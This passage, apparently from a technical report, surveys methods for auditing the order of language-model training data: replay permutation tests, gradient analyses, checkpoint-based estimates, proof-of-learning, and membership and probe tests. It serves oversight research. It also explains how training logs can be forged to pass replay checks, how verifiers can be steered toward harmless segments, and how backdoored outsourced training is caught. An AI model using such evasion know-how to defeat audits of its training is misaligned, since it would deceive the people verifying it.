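Removal scores can't show what another order would have done, but an auditor can find out by rearranging the data and training again. Repeating a whole language-model run usually costs too much, so the auditor would start from a checkpoint and replay only a short stretch of training, or *window*. Some researchers have tried to avoid replay by looking for traces of order in the gradients, or by calculating the results of other orders from quantities measured during a single run. These methods need less computation, but their results are harder to interpret.

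### The replay test

The test compares the order that the developer used with random orders of the same examples:

1. Choose a window, a behaviour and a way to score it, such as the average log-probability of a set of answers. Fix all of these before looking at any results.
2. Load the checkpoint from the start of the window, with its optimizer state. Train on the window's examples in the logged order and score the model.
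3. Return to the checkpoint, put the same examples in a random order, then train and score again. Do this for 19 random orders.
4. Rank the 20 scores.

If the logged order was itself random, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it will have the highest score one time in 20. An auditor who raises an alarm only when it comes first therefore has a false-alarm rate of 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores. This is a *permutation test*. With m random replays, of which b score at least as high as the logged order, the p-value is

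p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

With 19 replays, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20. Testing at a 1% false-alarm rate takes 99 replays, and testing for shifts in either direction at 5% takes 39.

More replays also make the test more sensitive. If scores under random orders follow a bell curve, a logged order that scores two standard deviations above their average beats all 19 random ones about 65% of the time, and one that scores three above does so 97% of the time. With 99 replays, the auditor can raise an alarm whenever the logged order ranks in the top five and still have a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test then detects a logged order two standard deviations above the average about 92% of the time.

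The formula for order noise from Sweeney's work on optimizer memory can be used to estimate how far sorting moves a score. In a 16-step AdamW window with eight similar batches of mathematics and eight of code, putting all the mathematics first moves the score about 3.2 standard deviations from the average over random orders. Of the 12,870 ways to arrange the two subjects, this one moves the score furthest in that direction, so 19 random orders would almost never include a match.

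The random orders must follow the developer's stated rules. If the developer trained on short documents before long ones, replays that mix the two will make an openly published schedule look suspicious. Each step must also keep its original learning rate when the examples move. The auditor must then choose whether to shuffle whole batches or single examples. Shuffling batches tests only their order, while shuffling examples also tests the effect of which ones shared a batch. Running both versions would help separate the two explanations of the stride result in LeDoux's arithmetic experiment.

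The auditor should also replay the logged order instead of using the developer's next checkpoint, because different hardware or software could otherwise make the logged run differ from the others. Some order effects fade, especially those still held in the optimizer's running averages. To find out whether an effect lasts, the auditor can continue all 20 runs on the same later data before scoring them, though this takes more compute.

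Twenty runs through a window that covers 1% of training take a fifth as much compute as the original run. Testing the whole run this way would take 100 such windows and 20 times as much compute as the original.

A test of one window would probably miss a carefully chosen random seed. Suppose a developer picks the best of 1,000 seeds, which shifts the final result by 3.2 standard deviations. If the shift is spread evenly over 100 windows, it is about 0.32 standard deviations in each, and a test of one window would raise an alarm about 9% of the time.

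Pooling the windows works better. The auditor can replay each window once in the logged order and once in a random order, then add up the 100 differences. This would take as much compute as two training runs and would detect the chosen seed about four times in five. The calculation assumes that the windows' effects add up and last until the end of training.

### Dividing the gradient into content and order

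The replay test requires a behaviour to score. LeDoux instead measures how much of the gradient depends on order, without choosing a behaviour:

1. Train for one epoch in the actual order. Record each batch's gradient just before the network updates on it, and average these gradients into one vector.
2. Return to the start of the epoch and train for three separate epochs, each with a new shuffle. Average the gradients of each epoch in the same way.
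3. Average the three resulting vectors. Their shared direction stands for what the examples teach in any order.
4. Split the actual epoch's vector into a part along that direction, called content, and a remainder at right angles to it, called order.

Suppose the shuffled average points along the first of two axes and the actual vector is (1, 2.8). The content part has length 1 and the remainder 2.8. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the whole is 1 + 7.84 = 8.84, so the order-dependent share is 7.84/8.84, or 89%. In the reshuffled run, the remainder was also consistently about 2.8 times as long as the content part. The order-dependent share is a fraction of the gradient's squared norm, although the paper often calls it a share of the norm.

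The average share was 83% for the stride order, 84% for the fixed random order, 87% with fresh shuffling and 89% for the data sorted by answer. A high share is not enough to detect an order effect, because ordinary shuffling produces one too. The two networks that learned the task had the lowest shares. The share measures the size of the order-dependent part within one epoch, but a lasting effect depends on whether that part keeps the same direction from one epoch to the next.

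LeDoux also reports an "alignment" of 0.25 to 0.41. According to the paper's list of metrics, this is the cosine between the actual gradient and the shuffled average. LeDoux describes it as the alignment between the order and content parts, and takes it as a sign that order carries partly independent information. But those two parts are at right angles by construction, so their alignment must be zero. The reported cosine adds no evidence beyond the order-dependent share, because at any one measurement that share is one minus the square of the cosine.

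The shares are probably too high as well. Using only three shuffles leaves noise that tilts the direction of the shuffled average, which shortens the projection of the actual gradient onto it. LeDoux describes the shares as lower bounds, arguing that this noise makes the content part look longer, but the noise lengthens the shuffled average, not the projection.

The size of the error can be estimated with a simple model. Give every epoch's average gradient a common part of length 1 and a random part of length s, with the random parts of different epochs at right angles. The true share is then s²/(1 + s²), but three shuffles give

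1 − 1/[(1 + s²)(1 + s²/3)]

A measured share of 87% corresponds to a true share of about 74%. Ten shuffles of the same data would have given about 80%.

An auditor could turn the share into a significance test by treating each shuffled epoch as if it were the actual one and comparing the results. With three shuffles, however, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4, and each measurement requires three extra epochs. A language model trained in a single pass has no repeated epochs, so the auditor would have to use a window instead.

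### The cross-term at a single step

LeDoux also tries to measure the cross-term directly, for ten consecutive batches at a time. After AdamW has updated the network on batch A, the program calculates batch B's gradient. It then moves the parameters a tiny distance along A's gradient and calculates B's gradient again. Dividing the change in B's gradient by the size of the move approximates H_B g_A, and multiplying by the learning rate gives the cross-term.

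In the bracket derivation, B's observed gradient is its gradient before the update on A, minus the cross-term. LeDoux therefore adds the cross-term back to calculate the earlier gradient, which is again called content. The table gives average lengths over the first 500 epochs.

| Order | Cross-term | Calculated content | Observed gradient | Cross-term divided by observed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
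| Stride | 117.0 | 115.7 | 3.8 | 31 |
| Fixed random | 122.6 | 121.2 | 3.4 | 36 |
| Reshuffled | 330.7 | 328.1 | 6.1 | 54 |
| Sorted by answer | 60.4 | 61.4 | 11.2 | 5 |

For every order except the answer-sorted one, the cross-term and the content point in almost exactly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.999. The method of calculation guarantees this match, because adding a vector to one 36 times as long can turn the longer one by at most 1.6 degrees. The match would appear even if the observed gradient were pure noise, so it does not support LeDoux's conclusion that order acts through tiny differences between two huge vectors that nearly cancel.

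The calculated content is also implausibly large, with a length of 328. With fresh shuffling, B is another random batch, so its gradient before the update on A should be about as long as the other gradients at that stage, or roughly 6. Measuring that gradient directly would take one more pass through the network and show which figure is right.

One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the expansion holds only for small steps, over which the gradient changes in proportion to the movement. A correction 30 to 55 times as long as the observed gradient suggests that the expansion did not hold here. The calculation also assumes plain gradient steps, but the network was trained with AdamW. In the reshuffled run, AdamW's updates were on average 101 times as long as plain gradient steps and pointed mostly in other directions.

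Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, was active in the experiment and may also have distorted the measurement. If B's two gradients were calculated with different parts switched off, they would differ even without any movement, and dividing by a very small distance would magnify the difference.

In the fixed random run, a difference equal in length to the gradient would give a cross-term of about 119, close to the reported 122.6. The same estimate is roughly right for the stride and reshuffled runs but far too high for the answer-sorted run. Repeating the measurement without dropout would settle the question.

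### Signals that compare different steps

Some of LeDoux's other measurements did differ between the orders. One was the correlation between the current batch's gradient and those from 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps earlier, which was by far the largest for the answer-sorted data. For the stride order, it peaked early, while the network was forming its main frequencies. The correlations were much weaker for the fixed random order, although the network learned the task with that order too.

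With the answer-sorted data, the cosine between average gradients from successive epochs ranged from −0.97 to 0.96, and about 70% of the pairs pointed in opposing directions. With fresh shuffling, the cosine stayed between −0.21 and 0.50.

The table adds two more candidates. *Amplification* is the length of AdamW's update divided by the length of a plain gradient update. *Path efficiency* is the straight-line distance between the starting and final parameters, divided by the total distance travelled.

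| Order | Average amplification | Amplification late in training | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride | 175 | 212 | 0.0049 |
| Fixed random | 246 | 345 | 0.0037 |
| Reshuffled | 101 | about 100 | 0.0009 |
| Sorted by answer | 58 | 6 | 0.0008 |

These differences may reflect how well the networks learned rather than the order of the data. AdamW divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so amplification tends to rise when gradients shrink, as they often do once a network has learned its task. A network that learned well from shuffled data might show the same rise.

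The runs also differed in length, since the stride run stopped after 487 epochs and the reshuffled run continued for 5,000. On a random walk, path efficiency falls with the square root of the number of steps, so the extra length alone could make the reshuffled run's efficiency about 3.2 times lower. The actual difference was about 5.6-fold.

LeDoux took these detailed measurements on only one run per order, too few to estimate an error rate, and leaves monitors with known false-positive rates to future work. An auditor could get a false-alarm rate for any of these signals by calculating the signal for the logged order and for 19 replays of the same window in random order. An alarm would mean that the order was unusual, not that it was harmful, since an ordinary curriculum that runs from easy examples to hard ones could trigger one.

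### Predicting the better of two orders

The bracket formula can predict the effect of order without training in both orders. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney uses it to decide whether training on source A or source B first will give a lower loss on a target dataset. The calculation takes three gradients (for A, B and the target) and two Hessian-vector products, each taking about twice as long as a gradient. Sweeney evaluates the target's gradient at a point near where both orders end up, reached by moving from the starting point along both sources' downhill directions at once.

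The instruction-tuning test trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, using task types from a public dataset as the sources. A second test used preference optimization. The long-horizon trials trained Llama-3.2-1B on text from different domains. In every case, Sweeney made the prediction once, at the start, and compared it with the result of training in both orders. The table shows how often the prediction was right. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

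| Steps on each source | Instruction tuning | Preference optimization | Llama, plain gradient descent | Llama, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 93.0% | – |
| 5 | – | – | 94.3% | 47.7% |
| 10 | – | – | 89.4% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 57.1% |
| 50 | – | – | 65.3% | 46.7% |

The bracket at the starting point describes the first few steps well but becomes less relevant as the parameters move away. With AdamW, its predictions were little or no better than guessing. This fits Sweeney's finding that the optimizer's memory creates a larger order effect, which the plain bracket leaves out. An exploratory version that includes the optimizer state was right 59.6% of the time at ten steps, but an auditor of a typical language model would need much better predictions.

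The main language-model tests also trained only two weight matrices in the last layer, about 1% to 2% of the parameters. When Sweeney trained the same kinds of matrices in the last eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 80.9%. Estimating curvature less precisely, from the difference between two nearby gradients as LeDoux does, reduced accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points.

An auditor cares most about large effects, and the score did not always predict those more accurately. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, its accuracy rose from 87.7% over all decisions to 95.7% over the quarter of decisions with the largest differences in loss. For Llama-3.2-1B, it fell from 92.0% to 82.4%.

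The method's main advantage is speed. On the Llama model, a prediction took 0.8 seconds, while training in both orders took 10.8 seconds at 20 steps per source and 26.6 seconds at 50. The score also extends to many sources, because the pairwise effects can be added. With 85 programming languages as sources, Python as the target and one step on each source, the predicted order did better than about 99% of 500 random orders.

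An auditor could use the same sums to check an order that was already used in training. Once the auditor has calculated the pairwise scores for a window, adding them up for the logged order and for thousands of random ones takes little computing. The auditor would then replay only the windows in which the logged order ranks near an extreme. Sweeney designed the method to choose a good order, so its ability to find a suspicious one still needs testing. The target must also be a loss with a gradient, such as the loss on a set of refusals. For the target, Sweeney suggests a capability that the developer wants to protect.

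*Commutator Memory*, the follow-up paper by Sweeney (2026), may help an auditor who can supply relevant text but doesn't know what to look for in it. Its method divides the predicted difference in loss among the tokens in the model's vocabulary to show the words on which the two orders differ most. When Sweeney repeated the calculation with separate batches, or with the measured difference between the two trained models, 82% to 99% of the top 20 tokens were the same, compared with 35% to 49% for random changes to the parameters. Giving less weight to the ten tokens with the largest predicted share closed a median of 32% of the loss gap in Qwen-3-4B.

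An auditor can also use the bracket to match two trained models to the orders that produced them. Sweeney did this correctly in 92% of cases after one plain gradient step on each source. But the auditor would need both models, and the trace of the order fades with further training.

### Estimating other orders from stored checkpoints

A bracket score predicts which order is better. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, try to estimate the parameters that another order would have produced. They train once in a reference order and save a checkpoint θ_t before every step t. For each pair of checkpoint and batch, they calculate the update Γ that Adam would make and estimate its derivative Γ′. They compress both with random projections to save space.

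To estimate a new order, the program starts from the same initial parameters and works forward. If γ_t is the estimate so far and B is the next batch in the new order, the next estimate is

γ_(t+1) = γ_t − η[Γ(θ_t, B) + (γ_t − θ_t)Γ′(θ_t, B)]

The first term in the brackets is the update that B would have caused at the reference checkpoint. The second term corrects that update for the distance between the two runs. A more elaborate version adds a second-order correction.

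Yang and colleagues tested this on a model with 636 million parameters, trained for one epoch on Wikipedia articles. They divided the data into 8 to 256 batches and trained the model in ten random orders for each number of batches. The average error in the estimated perplexity was between 0.0085 and 0.0703, depending on the method and the number of batches. For comparison, they also guessed at random between the lowest and highest true results. The table shows the average error of those guesses and each method's error as a percentage of it.

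| Batches | Error of random guess | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0205 | 80% | 41% |
| 16 | 0.0917 | 71% | 77% |
| 32 | 0.0373 | 78% | 52% |
| 64 | 0.0644 | 69% | 50% |
| 128 | 0.0575 | 65% | 49% |
| 256 | 0.0471 | 44% | 78% |

Both methods beat the random guess every time, but that is a weak standard. If the true results are spread evenly over their range, always guessing the middle of the range would give an error about three-quarters as large as the random guess does. Each method's error is below that level in four of the six cases. Both methods also beat the random guess on models with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters, though only in runs of 8 and 16 batches.

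The perplexities are surprisingly low. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and the paper reports 1.44 for a randomly ordered run of only eight updates. Until somebody explains this, it is hard to know how much an error of 0.02 would matter on ordinary text.

A search based on the estimates found better orders. With 256 batches, the best order from the second-order method gave a perplexity of 1.318, compared with 1.370 for a random order. The method had predicted 1.346 for that order, so its prediction error was more than half the size of the improvement.

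As described, the method also has a problem with Adam. Each stored update uses running averages from the reference run, but in the new order those averages would include gradients from different batches. The estimates therefore leave out part of the optimizer-memory effect.

Preparing for every possible order requires a gradient calculation for each combination of checkpoint and batch. With 256 batches, that is 65,536 calculations, as many as in 256 training runs. For a 143,000-step run like those of the Pythia models, the total would be about 20 billion. After this preparation, each new order takes little computing, and Yang and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 132.6 times over retraining. This could help an auditor search thousands of orders within a short window. With only 19 orders to compare, real replays are better because they add no approximation error.

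### Why the behaviour has to be named in advance

The methods need different records, and all but the replay test need further development before an auditor could rely on them:

| Method | What the auditor must have | What still has to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Replay test | Starting checkpoint with optimizer state, data-order log, training code, a scored behaviour | Try it on runs with known order effects |
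| Gradient decomposition | The same records, but no behaviour | Find a measure that separates lasting effects from ordinary noise |
| Signals across steps | Gradients or optimizer statistics from many steps | Establish false-alarm rates on normal runs |
| Bracket score | Starting checkpoint, the batches, a target loss | Make it work with AdamW and over longer windows |
| Estimates from stored checkpoints | A checkpoint for every step, the batches, a scored behaviour | Track the optimizer's memory and test behaviours other than perplexity |

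The methods that don't require specifying a behaviour of interest can find an unusual order but can't show whether it did harm. LeDoux makes the related point that every run has a lot of order noise, and that finding a consistent signal in it requires knowing which directions in parameter space to watch, which depends on the behaviour of interest.

Testing many behaviours at once works less well than choosing one in advance. An auditor who runs 100 independent tests at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the auditor can find each run's most extreme score across all 100 behaviours, measured in standard deviations, and rank the runs by that score. But each run then has 100 chances to produce an extreme score by luck. With 19 random replays, if the logged order raises a single behaviour by three standard deviations, this test raises an alarm only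 about 11% of the time, compared with 97% if the auditor had named that behaviour in advance.

One compromise is to search many behaviours in one window and then test the most suspicious behaviour in a different window. The test can't reuse the first window, because a logged order that scored unusually high there by chance would do so again against new replays. This approach would miss a behaviour that the order affects only in the first window.

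## How to establish which order was used

The replay test ranks the developer's order against random ones, so its result means little if the developer's log is wrong. A developer might have lost the log, falsified it, or recorded the intended order instead of the actual one. Auditors can check a log by repeating parts of the training. They can also look for traces of the order in the finished model, because language models tend to retain examples from late in training better than earlier ones.

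### What a developer has to record

An auditor can regenerate a shuffle from the random seed and the sampler code, but this gives only the intended order. Malicious code can rearrange the data after the shuffle, as in the attacks on the sampler. The log of the order used therefore has to be recorded at the last point before the data enter the network. It also needs a *hash* of each batch, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.

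| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the examples in each batch, step by step | They give the order and show which examples shared a batch |
| A hash of each batch | It ties the identifiers to exact contents |
| Sampler code and random seed | The auditor can compare the intended order with the actual one |
| Rules for packing, cropping and other processing | The same documents can produce different training sequences |
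| Learning rate and other settings at each step | A replay must apply the same updates |
| Checkpoints with optimizer state | Without AdamW's running averages, a replay goes wrong from its first step |
| Software versions and hardware | Different chips round numbers differently |

A record of the training order takes up little space. Pythia-6.9B trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 146 million sequences. At eight bytes per identifier, the log would take up about 1.2 gigabytes. A single checkpoint of that model with AdamW's two running averages takes up about 83 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so checkpoints take up nearly all the storage.

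### Models with a public data order

The research group EleutherAI publishes the exact order of the training data for its Pythia models. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this order and the ordered pretraining data of three generations of OLMo models in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*.

One Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters is labeled "deduped", meaning that its developers removed duplicates from the training data. Using the public training order, Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model's predictions follow the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, so the label is almost certainly wrong. Researchers often use this model to study how training unfolds.

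The OLMo 2 developers also released three versions of the last phase of pretraining at each of two model sizes. The versions used different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens, about 1% of the pretraining data. An auditor can compare them, without training anything, to see what changing the order did.

### Repeating parts of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, describe a way to check a training record without repeating the whole run:

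1. The developer saves the parameters every k steps. For every step, the developer also records which examples were in the batch, a hash of them and the training settings.
2. The developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier loads one saved checkpoint, trains on the listed batches for k steps and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint.
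4. If the distance between them is small enough for hardware noise to explain it, that segment passes.

A developer with private data can publish only the hashes at first and reveal the examples for the segments that the verifier picks.

*Proof-of-Learning* deals with disputes over who owns a model. It guards against a thief who has the finished model and wants to fake a training record with less computation than real training would take. In an order audit, the suspect is the developer, who has the true record and may need to change only a few lines of it.

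*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a similar check to help a public data trust find out whether developers had trained only on the trust's data. The paper's version of the record includes the optimizer state. It also warns that companies may not want to hand over their checkpoints.

Jia and colleagues save computation by repeating only the segments where the parameters change most, because faked records tend to contain big jumps, but a false order need not produce one. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) also shows that a cheat can exploit this rule to steer the verifier towards harmless segments, and that nobody can yet prove the method secure.

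Choosing segments at random after the developer has submitted the record prevents the steering. But if 5 of 100 segments are false and the verifier repeats 10, the chance of including at least one false segment is only about 42%. In the census experiment by Ganesh and colleagues, the last batches largely determined the gap between men and women, so a verifier should always repeat the end of the run.

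The spacing of the checkpoints matters too, because training on the same batches in two different orders can produce nearly the same final parameters. In the earlier one-parameter example with plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the two orders ended 0.0004 apart, so a verifier who tolerates an error of 0.001 would accept either. After the first step, the parameter was 0 in one run and 0.04 in the other, a gap 100 times as large, so a checkpoint saved between the two steps would show which batch came first.

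### Fixing the shuffle before training

Instead of asking afterwards what the order was, a verifier can require the developer to follow one that nobody designed. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, derive the random seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the examples, H is a public hash function, ∘ joins its outputs end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. Public random number generators then turn s into the starting parameters and the data order. Changing a single character anywhere in the dataset gives an unrelated order, so a developer who later claims to have used other data must also claim another order, which won't match the checkpoints.

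This prevents a developer from constructing an order, but they can still choose a shuffle that has the effect they want. They can pick from about 4.3 billion shuffles by changing the number r, and can get more by making trivial edits to the data. Testing each shuffle still requires a training run, or at least an estimate of what one would produce.

A verifier could close the gap by drawing r, for instance from a public lottery, only after the developer has published the dataset's hash. The developer would also have to report every draw. Otherwise, it could abandon runs that turned out badly and ask for a new r each time.

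The scheme doesn't require shuffling all the data at once. Developers who want a curriculum can build it into the public generator, and those who receive data in instalments can derive a new seed for each instalment, provided that each is large enough. But the scheme doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer would have to fix the seed before the data exist.

A developer may not have used the order it promised, so Choi and colleagues also test the checkpoints. For each example, they subtract the loss on the example from the average loss on text outside the training set. This difference measures *memorization*, and it should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example.

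Researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, examples were memorized most at the checkpoint just after the segment of training that contained them. When the researchers assigned the examples to segments using a different random order, the pattern disappeared. Pythia models showed the same pattern, and it was clearer in the larger ones. Testing 1% of the examples in each segment adds about 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

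The test's main weakness for an order audit is its low resolution. It can show whether an example belongs to its segment, but not where in the segment's 1,000 steps the model trained on it. Memorization also seems weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. And the test can't find examples that the developer left out of the log. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to a segment, memorization of the listed examples looked normal. But the parameters changed unusually much in that segment, which would give a verifier reason to repeat its training, and the repeated training didn't reproduce the saved checkpoint.

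### Forged records

A training record can pass a replay and still be false. Thudi, Jia and colleagues point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that two different batches can produce nearly the same update. A developer can therefore keep the true checkpoints but list examples that were not used to produce them.

In the six-number example, a developer could submit a false order and still pass a replay check. Suppose it trained on (4, 6), then (2, 12), then (8, 10), so that the first batch had only low labels and the last only high ones. The batch averages are 5, 7 and 9. The rising run in which every batch is balanced, (2, 8), (4, 10) and (6, 12), has the same averages, and both sequences use each of the six numbers once. If the developer submits the balanced sequence, a replay will reproduce every checkpoint exactly.

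A real network has millions of parameters, which are harder to match than one. Thudi and colleagues searched for substitutes by drawing many random batches and keeping the one whose update was closest to the original batch's. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, they replaced batches that contained a particular picture with batches that didn't. The resulting parameters differed from the true ones by less than 10⁻⁴, and by about 10⁻⁶ with large enough batches. Thudi and colleagues also proved that suitable substitutes become almost certain to exist as batches grow, because the averages of large random batches are alike. They concluded that a log alone can't prove which data a developer used.

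In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) reply that these differences are small but still far larger than hardware noise. They repeated single training steps many times and measured how far the results were from the saved checkpoints. The table gives the largest distances for a small digit classifier on two types of graphics processor (GPU).

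| Software setting | Same type of GPU | Other type of GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times as large as the largest hardware error. With bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in language-model training, the error was still about 100 times as large. Listing whole batches in the wrong order also replaces every example at a given step, so a step-by-step replay should usually detect it.

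Moving single examples between batches is harder to detect. With bfloat16 and one replacement in a batch of 100, the error was at most about ten times the hardware noise, and sometimes no larger than the noise itself. Language-model batches often hold far more than 100 sequences, so a single replacement would be even harder to detect. Forging was easiest for examples that the model already predicted well, since their gradients are small.

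The reply also depends on a well-chosen error threshold. Baluta and colleagues argued that verifiers should accept no error, because the same seeds, software and hardware always give the same result. Suliman and colleagues agree that this works when the original hardware is available. Otherwise, a verifier who calibrates the threshold on one type of GPU may reject an honest record from another.

Fixing the shuffle in advance is a better defence against forging, because a forger must be free to choose substitute batches. If the developer of the six-number model had committed to a published order, the verifier would compare the submitted batches with it. Thudi and colleagues do not restrict the data order and leave such restrictions to later work. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses cryptography to let a developer prove facts about the training without revealing the data, and it includes defences against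 two known ways of finding substitute batches.

### Exact replays on different hardware

Hardware noise arises because computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different sequence can change the last digits. Different GPUs divide up sums differently, and the resulting differences grow over many steps. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) remove these differences by calculating at higher precision than the model needs and rounding the intermediate results.

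Rounding alone isn't enough, because if the developer's GPU gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore records the direction of rounding, and the auditor copies it. But if the developer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both round to 3, and copying "down" would turn the auditor's result into 2. To avoid this, the developer records the direction only for values far enough from a whole number.

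With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical results on three types of GPU when they trained a 23-million-parameter image classifier and fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Because the results match exactly, the verifier needs no error threshold, and hashes can replace most of the stored checkpoints.

The developer arranges the hashes in a *Merkle tree*, in which each hash covers the ones below it and the top hash covers the whole run. An auditor repeats the training and builds a second tree. If the top hashes differ, the two parties compare hashes further down until they find the first step where they disagree. With a hash for each of 143,000 steps, this takes about 18 comparisons, and a judge has to repeat only one step. If the developer misreported the order, the disagreement would begin at the first wrong batch.

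To build the second tree, the auditor has to repeat the whole run, which is rarely affordable for a large language model. Cryptographic proofs would avoid the repetition, but Srivastava and colleagues cite a recent system that takes 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 inputs for an image classifier. Secure hardware is another option, but it slows training, and an attacker who extracts the secret key from even one GPU can undermine the guarantee.

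A customer who rents computing power can instead compare results from several providers. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) split a training run into short segments and send some of them to more than one cloud provider. Honest providers return similar models, so one with a backdoor is an outlier. In a test where half the providers were malicious, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. It assumes that the providers don't collude.

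The method counts data order among the normal differences between honest providers, so a provider that secretly reshuffled the data might pass. A customer could instead specify the exact order of each segment and use the same comparison to look for departures from it.

### Later examples leave stronger traces

An auditor can test whether a finished model fits a claimed training order even without checkpoints. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare a language model's memory to a palimpsest, a reused parchment on which the erased writing often remains faintly visible, because later training examples partly cover earlier ones.

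They designed their test for a developer who suspects that somebody else's model is a modified copy. The developer takes a random sample of n training examples and calculates the log-likelihood of each under the suspect model, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text. The test statistic is the Spearman rank correlation, ρ, between these log-likelihoods and the steps at which the original model trained on the examples. If the developer shuffled the data at random and the suspect model is independent, ρ should be close to zero, and

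t = ρ √((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

approximately follows a known distribution that gives the p-value.

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With a correlation of 0.01, a sample of 10,000 gives a t of 1, which is too small to count as evidence. A million examples give a t of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Some texts are easier to predict than others whatever the order, which adds noise. Subtracting the log-likelihoods from an unrelated model removes much of this noise, and with this correction the test needed only about a tenth as many examples.

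Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The three weakest results for Pythia came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting their original training text.

The traces also survive further pretraining. The order of the first epoch was still detectable in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model after another 544 billion tokens (p < 10⁻¹⁰), and in a later version of OLMo after 2.3 trillion more tokens (p < 10⁻⁴).

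A second test requires only text written by the suspect model. The developer repeats the last part of the original training with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained models. For very small models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens of text. So the data order in even a short final stretch of training leaves a statistical trace in the model's text, although a reader might never notice it.

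An auditor could use the first test on the developer's own model. A strong correlation would show that the claimed order is related to the real one, but it wouldn't verify every line of the log. If the developer gave random false positions for 5% of the examples, the correlation would shrink by only about 5%, and the p-value could still be very small.

A dishonest developer could also invent an order by ranking the examples by their likelihood under the finished model and adding noise. The test would then find a correlation that the developer had planted. Its p-value is valid only if the claimed order was fixed independently of the finished model, which is another reason to publish a hash of the order before training. A deliberate curriculum causes a similar problem, because text that gets steadily easier will have rising likelihoods even under an unrelated model.

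### Recency in the activations

A model's activations can also reveal the order of its training stages. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, gave 16,000 famous people made-up names and divided the names into six groups. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about one group after another, with five epochs for each. They then asked the model what each name meant and recorded its activations.

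The average activations of the six groups lay roughly along a straight line, in training order. The researchers had picked the line's direction by comparing the first group with the last, so the positions of those two were expected. But a direction based only on the fifth and sixth groups also put the other four in the right order. The lines from four separate runs with different data were roughly parallel.

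Next they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, to tell names in the first group from names in the sixth. It was right more than 90% of the time on names it had not been trained on. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones.

Three controls brought the accuracy down to the 50% expected from guessing: mixing all six groups from the start, using a model without fine-tuning, and shuffling the probe's labels. In a two-stage version, the researchers matched the early and late names on measures such as the size of the activations and the model's confidence. This made little difference to the probe's accuracy at most positions in the text.

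After another 30 epochs of training on all the groups mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63% but stayed above chance. An auditor might therefore be able to partly check a dated list of stages even after later training on shuffled data.

The signal reflects more than time. Training on an old group again moved that group to the recent end of the line, and training on a group for 15 epochs instead of 5 moved it in the same direction. The signal is also much weaker for individual examples. When both stages covered the same names but with different questions, probes correctly identified which stage contained a question only about 60% of the time, and they could no longer do so after mixed training.

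These experiments used artificial data and models with at most 8 billion parameters. The probe also needs some names whose stage is already known, so an auditor would have to start with a partial record. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest using the direction found in fine-tuning to study the order of pretraining data, but they haven't tried it.

Even a complete and accurate log doesn't show how the order affected the model. In the six-number example, nothing in the log of the rising run indicates that the final model is unsafe, and an auditor would still have to replay the run in another order to learn that the order made the difference.
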